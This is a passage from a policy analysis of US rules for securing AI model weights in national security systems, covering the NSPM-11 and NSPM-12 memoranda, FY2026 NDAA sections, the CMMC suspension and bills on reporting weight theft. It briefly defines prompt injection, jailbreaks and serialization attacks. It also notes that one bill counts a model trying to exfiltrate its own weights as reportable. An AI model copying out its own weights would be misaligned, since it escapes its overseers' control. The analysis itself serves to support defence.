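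The National Manager can still act alone in an emergency, when a threat is substantial or intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack these systems and is able to. If the NSA learned that a foreign service was about to steal a model from a contractor's classified data centre, the National Manager could order the agency that hired the contractor to have the outgoing connection cut that day.

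Lasting rules now have to go through the committee. Trump gave it until 10 September to decide which of the National Manager's earlier binding directives to keep as its own. The National Manager is then to rescind the originals as appropriate. The NSA supplies the committee's staff, measures how well agencies protect their systems, and can test a system for weaknesses after notifying the agency's chief information officer. But it can apparently no longer impose a standing requirement by itself, so HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* seems only half right to describe the change as expanding the NSA's authority. New requirements may therefore take longer, though the departments that have to carry them out will have helped write them.

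NIST's standards apply to national security systems as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, so if NIST moved its control on exfiltration into the high baseline, the change would probably apply to classified systems too. The rules are more prescriptive for encryption, where the National Manager sets the minimum requirements, and for cross-domain solutions, devices that let selected data pass between networks with different classification levels.

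Many civilian departments also own national security systems, and Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* says these departments have defended their systems to a much lower standard than military and intelligence agencies have. Trump made OMB responsible for checking, with the NSA's help, that civilian agencies comply. Every agency must also update an inventory of its national security systems each year. The inventory counts systems, so it would not show how many copies of a model an agency holds.

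Measures that carry out NSPM-12 may not impede the activities of the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. An agency could cite this broad limit against any rule that slowed its work, such as a tight cap on outgoing data.

### What Biden required in Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed his main order on AI in national security, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25. It classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for others to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. Its only specific instruction about these artifacts required the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to them.

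The main security requirement for models on the government's own systems was a single paragraph. Biden gave the National Manager 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems and required agencies to implement it. He did not specify any methods. The deadline, 23 March 2025, fell two months after he left office.

The National Manager could build on guidance that the NSA (2024) had published in April 2024 for defence contractors and national security system owners that run AI systems built by others. According to BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems*, the guidance advised them to protect weights by hardening interfaces, using hardware protection and isolating storage. RAND recommends much the same at its middle levels, but the NSA's measures were best practices that nobody had to adopt.

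The Biden White House also told the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to help several agencies use the same general-purpose AI systems, with controls on sensitive data. It told the Energy Department to prepare for the "rapid and secure transfer" of models, including companies' proprietary ones, to its sites for testing nuclear risks. That instruction is fairly good evidence that officials expected to receive weights, not just to query models over a network.

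Most of Biden's other rules for agencies dealt with how they used AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), had to list prohibited uses and set minimum practices for high-impact ones.

### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. The memorandum does not mention model weights, but it defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which covers theft, tampering and loss of service.

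Section 2(b) makes commercial and open-source models the normal choice. An agency may customise a model or build its own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The Energy Department's laboratories are obvious candidates, since Trump separately told the department to develop AI for national security through its Genesis Mission. Agencies must make the models they customise or build available to the rest of the national security enterprise where possible, so a model that one agency built for security reasons may end up at several agencies.

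Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a model that military or intelligence staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

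The surest way to stop a company from switching off a model is to keep a copy of the weights on government machines, but the agency then has to guard that copy. Section 2(c) could also conflict with confidential computing, because a developer that holds the decryption key can stop the agency from using the model. To comply, the government would probably have to control the keys, and the developer would lose a protection against careless handling of the weights.

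Section 3(c) required the committee and OMB to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. Trump wanted it to be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, OMB's AI memorandum for civilian agencies. If the policy follows that memorandum closely, it will contain rules on how agencies use AI but few on protecting model weights.

Section 4(b) calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new AI computing sites with "appropriate high security requirements". Nobody has publicly defined "appropriate". This may be the memorandum's most urgent security provision, because walls that block radio signals and separate rooms for sensitive equipment are much easier to include in a new building than to add later. The plan must also include a test range for AI. The new sites and the test range both depend on funding from Congress.

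Section 4(f) directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA to start data and model exchanges that several enclaves (separately protected networks or parts of networks) can reach. Trump left open whether the exchanges will distribute files or work as shared services. Each agency that downloads a model has another copy to guard, whereas a shared service would let agencies send questions to one central copy, so the government may need fewer copies than it has now.

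An exchange would also have to control who can use each model. If an agency has fine-tuned a model on secret reports, only people cleared to read those reports should use it. An altered model could reach every agency in the exchange, but the exchange would also be a convenient place to check each model's signed fingerprint.

Section 5(e), the main provision on security, requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of the NSA to write a joint strategy, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices". The baseline could include encryption, limits on copies and two-person approval. But Trump, unlike Biden, did not instruct agencies to implement the result. The practices may therefore be non-binding until the committee turns them into a directive under NSPM-12.

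Section 5(f) requires standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that a "high-security" system meets its requirements. These methods could support a performance-based rule if testers had to try to copy the weights. But they could equally focus on whether the model gives reliable answers, and an agency would then learn little about whether the weights could be stolen.

### What the government has issued so far

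Trump gave officials 90 days for some of this work, until 3 September 2026, and 120 days for the rest, until 3 October.

| Section | What was due | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(c) | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | No public version by early December |
| 3(d) | Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| 4(b) | Plan for high-security computing sites | 3 September | No duty to publish |
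| 4(f) | Start of data and model exchanges | 3 October | No duty to publish |
| 5(e) | Strategy and baseline security practices | 3 October | No public version by early December |
| 5(f) | Test methods | 3 October | Publication only "where appropriate" |

The government appears not to have published the governance policy or the baseline practices by early December, three and two months after their respective deadlines. Officials may still have met both deadlines. They only had to send the baseline practices to the White House for review before publication, and the review has no time limit. The committee can issue its policy to agencies through a portal that the public can't access. But a delay would not be surprising, because Trump reorganised the committee a week after giving it this job and set it several other deadlines for the same summer.

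The classified annex may contain detailed rules on protecting model weights. Secret rules can bind an agency as firmly as public ones and reveal less to attackers, but developers may not be able to read them.

On 20 October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing incidents that involve "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The advice is useful for an agency that suspects a theft, but it is written for organisations in general and does not replace the missing baseline. The NSA office that worked on it used to be the AI Security Center, and its page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, includes protecting models from theft in its definition of the field.

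### Fast adoption and the number of copies

Trump wants the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Broad use is compatible with good security, because thousands of analysts can send questions through a text-only interface while only a few administrators have access to the weights.

Limiting the number of copies is harder. Networks of different classification are separate, so a model on one can't ordinarily serve users on another. If agencies installed eight commercial models on three networks, they would have 24 sets of weights to protect, or 48 with one backup of each. At SL3, RAND allows weights to be kept in only a few central locations. A cross-domain device could let people on one network query a model on another, which would reduce the number of copies but create a path between networks that would need defending.

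The timetable adds to the problem because agencies had until 3 October to speed up their purchasing of new models, the same day the baseline security practices were due. Trump did not tell them to wait for the practices. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the Department of Defense had already agreed with eight AI companies in May to use their products on classified networks.

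Models that arrive before the baseline still get the ordinary protection of a classified network, including cleared staff and isolation from the internet. They may lack protection designed for weights, such as a limit on copies or an interface that can't release the file. The greatest danger would probably be an employee with a clearance and a legitimate reason to be near the server. The committee could reduce this risk, with little delay to adoption, by requiring a register of copies and two-person approval from the day a model arrives.

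### Critics and defenders

Most of the public argument over NSPM-11 has been about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the government's power over AI companies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights "lip service". Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Neither criticism is about the theft of model weights, but the point about speed also applies to protecting them.

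The memorandum also has defenders outside the government. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and included the plan for secure computing among its useful steps. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that Trump had paired the push for adoption with instructions to guard advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. But the closest instruction, section 4(c), offers help to willing companies and sets no requirement for the copies of models that agencies hold.

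The fullest defence of the memorandum comes from Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on it by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen argues that the government depends on technology it cannot build, so it has to adopt that technology quickly while developing its own ways to check it. In his view, the government needs both speed and safeguards, and neither has to come at the expense of the other.

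This is a fair description of what Trump asked for. But agencies could act on the instruction to adopt AI as soon as he signed it, while officials had four months to complete the security practices. Nguyen himself says that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and those means depend largely on the test methods that section 5(f) calls for.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between the two presidents' memoranda but questions whether people will trust the current White House to carry out the responsible parts. The security provisions mostly support his view of continuity. Both presidents gave the NSA's director a leading part in writing the details, allowed four or five months for this work, and encouraged agencies to share models. The clearest difference is that only Biden told agencies to implement the result.

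### How easily one memorandum replaces another

NSM-25 lasted 19 months. Trump did not need a vote in Congress or a public consultation to replace it, and a future president could replace NSPM-11 just as easily. Trump wrote that NSPM-11 creates no legal right against the government, so developers could not sue to enforce it, and a company that hands over its weights would have to rely on its contract.

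But presidents do not always discard their predecessors' memoranda. National Security Directive 42 remained in force for nearly 36 years under six presidents. It mainly settled who was responsible for security, which gave a new president little reason to object. NSM-25 also contained rules on civil rights and discrimination, and the White House attacked it for imposing "ideological mandates". Its security requirement was lost with the rest, although nobody appears to have objected to it. A president who wanted rules on protecting weights to last would be wise to put them in a separate document.

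The two memoranda of June 2026 also handled existing rules differently. In NSPM-12, Trump had the committee decide which of the National Manager's binding directives to keep before the originals were withdrawn, so agencies always had rules to follow. In NSPM-11, he rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance immediately and ordered replacements due months later. General security rules for classified networks continued to apply, but any AI guidance that the National Manager had issued under NSM-25 probably lapsed on 5 June.

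Rules on classified information have their own legal basis, so they do not depend on either president's AI policy, and they cover a model that an agency has fine-tuned on classified files. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a March notice from the office that oversees classification, covers handling classified and other controlled information with AI tools. The classification rules are less helpful for an unmodified commercial model, whose weights are valuable to a foreign state even though they contain no government secrets.

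Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main assurance and accountability measures into defence and intelligence legislation, and to fund computing power and independent evaluation. A statute would survive a change of president, and Congress could use it to require agencies to follow the baseline practices once they exist, which section 5(e) does not do.

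## The 2026 defense authorization act and AI security at the Pentagon

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to secure its AI. The act became law on 18 December 2025, more than five months before President Trump signed NSPM-11. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it a convenient place to put AI rules. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act.

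Two of these provisions deal mainly with security. Section 1512 requires a policy for AI across the Department of Defense. Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards, which the Secretary of Defense must impose on contractors. In both sections, Congress named the threats and left the choice of methods to the Department.

Congress was more specific elsewhere in the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1511, under which contracts for senior officials' secure mobile phones must require encryption and continuous monitoring. Section 1532 bans the Department from using models from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. Both provisions were easier to write than a rule on model weights would have been, because encryption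 for phones is well established and a ban needs no technical standard.

### A policy for the Department and a framework for contractors

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary must produce | A department-wide policy | A security framework, then purchasing rules |
| Deadline | 16 June 2026 | None, but a status update was due on 16 June 2026 |
| Model weights | Not named | Named in the definition of what the framework covers |
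| Theft | "Model extraction" and "data leakage" | "Unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data |
| Who has to comply | The Department | Contractors |
| Cost of slower development | No instruction | The Secretary must weigh it |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from the public AI law archive AGORA, requires a policy that addresses attacks that mostly involve tampering and misuse. In a model serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when a computer loads the file. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The policy must also address model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks and model extraction.

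Model extraction usually means rebuilding a model from its answers, as in the distillation described earlier, though some people also use the term for copying the weights file. An official writing the policy could therefore leave out the theft of weights and still claim to have covered the whole list. The Department's 2025 guide to securing AI systems also lacks a control on the exfiltration of weights, so it would be a poor basis for the policy unless officials added one.

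Section 1512 requires the Secretary to write and implement the policy. The policy must cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring them. These requirements would support regular checks of a model's fingerprint, for example, but Congress did not ask for any particular check.

### What section 1513 requires for model weights

Section 1513 is much clearer about theft. The definition in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any AI system the Department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and details of the algorithms.

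This definition may extend to a developer's own data centre. If the Department buys access to a commercial model, the developer's original copy of the weights is arguably a component of the system the Department acquired. The Department could protect that copy through a contract, although CISA cannot issue a directive about it. A company that sells only a model's answers over a network could argue that the Department acquired a service, not the model, so the new purchasing rules will need to settle whether the definition covers the weights in such cases.

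Congress also told the Department to make security "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering. This is a better measure for model weights than the civilian one in FIPS 199. Under section 1513, an official could not treat the theft of an unreleased model as a moderate problem just because the Department would keep operating.

The framework must also give priority to the most capable systems that attackers are likely to want, based on risk assessments and reports of actual threats. This attention to likely attackers makes it closer to RAND's security levels than to NIST's ratings.

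For these systems Congress set something close to a minimum standard. The strictest requirements on contractors must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This may be less demanding than it sounds, because national security systems range from isolated intelligence networks to systems in civilian departments that have had much weaker defences. The Department could cite either kind as its model.

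A commercial developer could not fully isolate its model weights as on an intelligence network, because it uses the same weights to serve the public over the internet. A tight cap on outgoing data would cut off most of those users. The developer could still put the weights behind a narrow interface, vet the staff who can reach them and use confidential computing where its chips support it. Full isolation is realistic for a version built specially for the Department, or for a model the developer has not yet released.

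### Narrow tailoring and the cost of delay

Under Section 1513, the Secretary is to tailor the purchasing rules as narrowly as practicable to each technology and the contractor's work with it. A contractor that only stores a backup of a model can keep the weights offline and have someone else hold the decryption keys. One that runs the model for users has to decrypt the weights on a server, and one that develops the model employs researchers who may need much fuller access. Applying one list of methods to all three would either make research impossible or leave the backup badly protected.

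Another clause, however, tells the Department to design the extra requirements for the most capable systems so that, as far as feasible, they suit all its software, with AI-specific components only where needed. Staff vetting and guarded buildings easily fit this instruction. Limits on the number of copies of a model's weights, or on functions that return the weights, would probably have to be AI-specific.

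The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Congress wants the Department to compare competing requirements openly, so that officials can see the drawbacks and security benefits of each. Two-person approval might take an hour for each new copy of a model, while moving a model to an isolated network might delay its use by months. Such a comparison would probably favour requiring approvals for every secret model and isolation for only a few.

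The result will depend heavily on who makes the comparison. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this duty with a strategy memo of January 2026, in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They think the Department will probably favour speed, and they want Congress to check that its analysis takes the risks seriously. The second remark is about alignment (whether a model does what people intend), so it is only indirect evidence of how Hegseth would treat theft. But it suggests he would want a strong reason for any rule that delayed a model by months.

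Even so, a Secretary who put speed first probably could not drop the strictest tier. The duty to weigh costs applies when the Department writes its purchasing rules, and the instruction to match national security systems has no exception for cost. But he could decide that hardly any models belong in that tier, since Congress set no capability test that would prevent this.

### The gap between the framework and its enforcement

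Congress wanted the framework to cover "all relevant aspects" of security for the Department's AI systems, including insider threats among the Department's own staff. The only enforcement it ordered is a change to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's purchasing rules, or a similar action directed at contractors. Contracting officers put clauses from these rules into contracts, where they bind the companies that sign but not, for example, an Army unit that runs a model on its own servers.

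| Where the weights are | Section 1512 policy | Section 1513 purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own data centre, which serves the Department over a network | Unclear | Probably |
| A contractor's data centre, which runs a copy for the Department | Yes | Yes |
| A military server run by the Department's staff | Yes | No |
| A military laboratory that trained the model itself | Yes | No |

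In the fourth case, the framework also may not apply to a model that the Department's own scientists trained, because it covers AI technology that the Department has "acquired". However, the list of subjects that the framework must cover refers more broadly to AI systems "of the Department of Defense", which would include such a model.

The Secretary can give orders to his own staff, and FISMA gives him separate powers over the Department's most critical systems. He could quickly close the gap by making the framework part of the section 1512 policy. But Congress did not tell him to do so, and until he does, a copy of a model on a military server could have weaker mandatory protection than the same model in a contractor's building.

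The gap will matter more as models move onto government machines. Both the May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies and NSPM-11's rule against letting a supplier disable a model are steps in that direction. Copies on classified networks at least get those networks' usual protection. The greater risk is probably on ordinary military networks, where a unit might fine-tune a small model on sensitive files and treat the result like any other program.

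According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6601 of the act directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance alone would not bind military units, but the Secretary could order them to follow it.

### Assessments under section 1533

Section 1533 applies to AI that the Department's staff use. It creates a team from across the Department, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, which must include security requirements. The Secretary then has until January 2028 to assess every major AI system against it. The Department may use other agencies' assessments, so it could draw on CAISI's work.

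A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and supports military operations or the Department's other functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Congress excluded systems that the Department uses only for research or testing and has not deployed.

The number of users is a poor guide to the harm a theft would do. A model without safeguards that only 40 military researchers were testing would fall outside the definition, even though a foreign state might want it more than anything else on the network. An office assistant with 100,000 users could fall inside it even if anyone can download its weights. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about performance, warning that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and they want Congress to ask how the Department will assess those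 systems.

They also worry about the timetable, since developers release new leading models many times a year and the first assessments may not be finished until two years after the act. But they accept that Congress had a reason not to write the standards itself, since a standard in a statute can soon become outdated and is hard to change.

### What the Department had to deliver in 2026

The section 1512 policy and the section 1513 status update were due on 16 June. A report to Congress on the Department's AI security practices was due by 31 August. The report had to identify gaps in protection, assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, and list any further powers or money the Department needed.

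The status update goes to the congressional defence committees and the report to the two Armed Services Committees. Congress did not require the Department to publish either document or the policy, so it is unclear whether the Department met its deadlines. A lack of public documents would be weak evidence of delay, because the Department could have delivered everything in private. In July, Basumallik and colleagues urged Congress to examine the June update closely but did not mention whether it had arrived. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the August report as still three weeks away.

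*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the framework has no deadline. Congress asked for a plan with timelines, milestones and sources of funding, but that plan is part of the framework. The Department therefore doesn't have to set a timetable for the framework until it has finished writing it.

Congress attached no funding condition to the AI security provisions, although it used one elsewhere in the act. Section 1509 limits the money for a command-and-control programme until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. If the Department is late on the AI security provisions, the committees will have to rely on letters, hearings and next year's act.

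### The suspension of contractor certification

Congress wanted the AI framework to build on the Department's existing schemes where feasible, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks how well contractors protect certain sensitive but unclassified government information. In Phase I, contractors assess themselves against a NIST standard, SP 800-171. Phase II was to begin on 10 November 2026 and would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

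On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II with immediate effect. It announced the decision in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which blames the programme for "prohibitive compliance costs" and for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Department also set up a task force to review the whole programme and report within 60 days.

A companion memo went further than a delay, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell in Byte Back (2026). Under the memo, contracting officers must remove from new solicitations any requirements for outside certification or for the stricter government-led assessments at CMMC's top level. They must do the same for existing contracts at the next convenient change. Contractors still have to protect defence information under an existing DFARS clause, and the Department still enforces the NIST standard through self-assessments and some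 government-led checks.

Despite the suspension, section 1513 still requires the Secretary to write the framework and impose it on contractors. He can do this through the purchasing rules without using CMMC, but he has lost the most obvious way to verify that contractors comply.

Even if Phase II of CMMC had gone ahead, the Department would have had to write new requirements to protect the most valuable weights, those of developers' general commercial models. CMMC probably would not cover these models, because companies train them on their own data for their own customers. It would probably cover a model that a contractor had fine-tuned on sensitive defence files.

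Self-assessment is a particularly weak check on those requirements. A company can easily confirm that it encrypts stored weights, but it may not know whether a determined employee could copy them, and it has a commercial reason to assume that none could. The False Claims Act provides some pressure, because the government can sue a company that knowingly makes false claims to win payment. The legal blog Byte Back warns that a contractor's self-assessment score could become "Exhibit A" in such a case. But investigators would first have to discover that the score was wrong, which might not happen until after a theft.

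The programme's history also suggests that binding AI rules may take a long time. CMMC began with a provision in the defence authorization act for 2020, and the Department did not finish the rules until autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. At that pace, contractors would not face binding requirements for AI until about the end of 2031.

### Industry's objections and the replies

Contractors objected to CMMC mainly because of its cost to small and medium-sized companies. The Department received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, to its request for comments, and more than half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who found certification expensive had the most reason to write, so the responses aren't a fair sample. Companies also complained that officials mark sensitive information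 inconsistently, which leaves contractors unsure what they have to protect.

Universities had similar concerns. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Department's experts. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a model for the Navy might have the same difficulties with an AI security rule.

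Some of the replies come from people who built the programme. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the Department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is "not the moment to loosen the standard". The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, accepts that the programme could cut duplicate paperwork and unnecessary cost, but defends its use of private assessors as the opposite of bureaucracy. It has an obvious interest in keeping them. A more independent argument for the programme is that, on the day of the suspension, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and 15 foreign partners warned that Russian attackers were targeting badly configured routers at defence companies and other organisations.

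This argument was about certifying ordinary contractors, and only part of it applies to AI developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, which can easily afford an assessor. Cost is a better objection for small companies and universities, but section 1513 already addresses it in principle by requiring that the rules be narrowly tailored. A university with a small model of little interest to a foreign state should face light requirements.

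Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. This objection is stronger for AI than for most technology, because a certificate issued in spring is poor evidence about a model that a company installs in autumn, with new servers and perhaps new staff. The best answer would be to add continuous monitoring to outside assessments, but during the suspension the Department has relied mainly on companies' reports about themselves.

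The suspension may also hurt contractors, because a certificate would have given a company evidence that it had taken its duties seriously. Without one, a company has to interpret the requirements alone and may be sued if it gets them wrong, which may be why the Washington Examiner warned of "a legal minefield for AI contractors".

The Department has not decided what will replace Phase II. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If officials redesign the programme now, they could include a separate check for model weights with little extra work. Adding one after contractors have adjusted to a new scheme would be harder.

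### Two bills on reporting stolen weights

Senators have proposed two bills that would require AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about stolen model weights. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, she and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the October bill in detail.

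| | S. 4656 | October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that develop or provide a model the Secretary designates as a frontier model | Those with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
| Deadline to report a theft of weights | 72 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery |
| Deadline for material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | 7 days | 7 days |
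| Routine disclosure | Nothing comparable in its reporting rules | Security practices and who has access to the weights, confirmed at least every 90 days |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June 2026 | Proposed in the Senate by 8 October 2026 |

S. 4656 defines a reportable theft broadly. A company would have to report any theft, unauthorized access or exfiltration of model weights, and any credible evidence of an attempt. An employee who opened the weights file without permission would trigger a report even if no copy left the company. The definition also covers a model that tries to exfiltrate its own weights or break into the systems that hold them.

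S. 4656 sets two reporting deadlines that could apply to the same weakness. A company would have 72 hours to report a weakness that could lead to a theft of weights, but seven days to report a vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. A cautious company would use the shorter deadline. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue guidance that might clear this up, but new contracts would have to contain the reporting clause after 30 days.

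The Secretary would also have to notify the Armed Services Committees within seven days after receiving a report or after the Department itself discovers an incident. Congress would therefore also learn of a theft from a military server. This would narrow the gap in section 1513, but only after the theft had happened.

Neither reporting scheme specifies how a company should protect its weights, but the Department can use a report to look for the same attacker elsewhere. Over time, the reports would also show which methods thieves use, and a future rule could be based on that record instead of RAND's pooled estimates.

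The October bill's routine disclosures might do more to prevent theft. If a developer had to list everyone with access to its weights, the Pentagon could compare the number with RAND's suggested limits, and the company might well remove some people's access before sending the list. But the Pentagon would then have to guard a list of the people a foreign intelligence service would want to bribe.

The $100 million contract threshold would probably cover the largest developers but miss many companies that only house a model. It is easy to administer and spares small firms, but a thief who takes the weights from a hosting company with a $20 million contract gets the same model. S. 4656 uses the model's significance instead, which better matches the harm. It may still miss a company that only stores weights, because it covers those that develop or provide the model.

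The October bill may have an easier path through Congress. S. 4656 would also restrict autonomous weapons, AI analysis of Americans and any use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two were central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A senator who wanted reports of stolen weights would have to take a position on all three restrictions too. The October bill has a sponsor from each party and focuses on reporting and voluntary guidance.

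### The authorization text for 2027

The next annual act is close to passage but is not yet law. In October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version passed by the full House with one from the Senate committee. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released what *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls the final version. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and had not resolved all their differences.

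Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. This software searches an organisation's networks for sensitive data, then identifies who can access it and how well it is protected. It could help the Department find stray copies of a model if the pilot counts model weights as sensitive data. A pilot is also a sensible way to learn what a method costs before making it compulsory, which OMB did not do before issuing its 2021 logging rule. But Section 234 would not by itself require the rest of the Department to use the software.

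In May an earlier draft from a House subcommittee proposed a broader programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Department, which the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets out. Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls it the first of its kind. It would cover AI that the Department develops, tests or operates as well as AI that it buys, so it would include the models on military servers that section 1513's purchasing rules don't cover. The same draft proposed a framework for putting new models into use quickly that would include security and authorization. If Congress enacts that framework, the officials who write it could require a register of copies and a fingerprint check before any model is installed, which would add little delay.

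## The Energy Department's laboratories and the nuclear secrecy rules

The Energy Department guards the designs of American nuclear weapons, so some of its laboratories already work under stricter secrecy rules than most agencies that might hold a large AI model. One of these laboratories runs a commercial model on a classified supercomputer, while the department is helping to build another model that anyone will be able to download. A member of Congress has proposed that the Pentagon consider using the nuclear rules as a template for protecting highly advanced AI.

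### Models in the laboratories

The department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons and belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the department. According to Horizon, the department's laboratories were the first to host leading commercial models in classified settings, and they might take on more testing of new models if CAISI's role shrinks.

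Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative with armed guards carried o3's weights into Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Developers will therefore give weights to a government laboratory at least sometimes, but nobody has shown that they will give them to CAISI. Keating writes that the Venado supercomputer moved to a secure network in August, so the weights may have spent three months on a less protected machine. In its 28 August announcement, the laboratory said only that the move happened "earlier this year".

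Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip, and Los Alamos National Laboratory ranked it the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in 2025. The three weapons laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Under the original agreement, up to 15,000 scientists were to have access to Venado and OpenAI's models, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The number of users is little guide to the risk of theft, but it affects what happens after a break-in. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Los Alamos official from Keating's article: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Officials may hesitate to switch off a model that thousands of colleagues rely on, even when investigators need them to.

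The department builds models mainly through the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The programme had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies play a large part, and Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, names Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. By comparison, the department's December 2025 funding included $30 million for a consortium on AI models, according to Lockwood, who argues that much of the December funding was existing money under a new label.

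Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the mission's first open-weight model, which has the same name and roughly a trillion parameters. As of July, the company planned to release it by the end of the year. Arcee, an American developer, supplies the computing power and trains the model, while the department's scientists choose the problems, provide data and judge the results. So the company is mainly responsible for guarding the weights before release.

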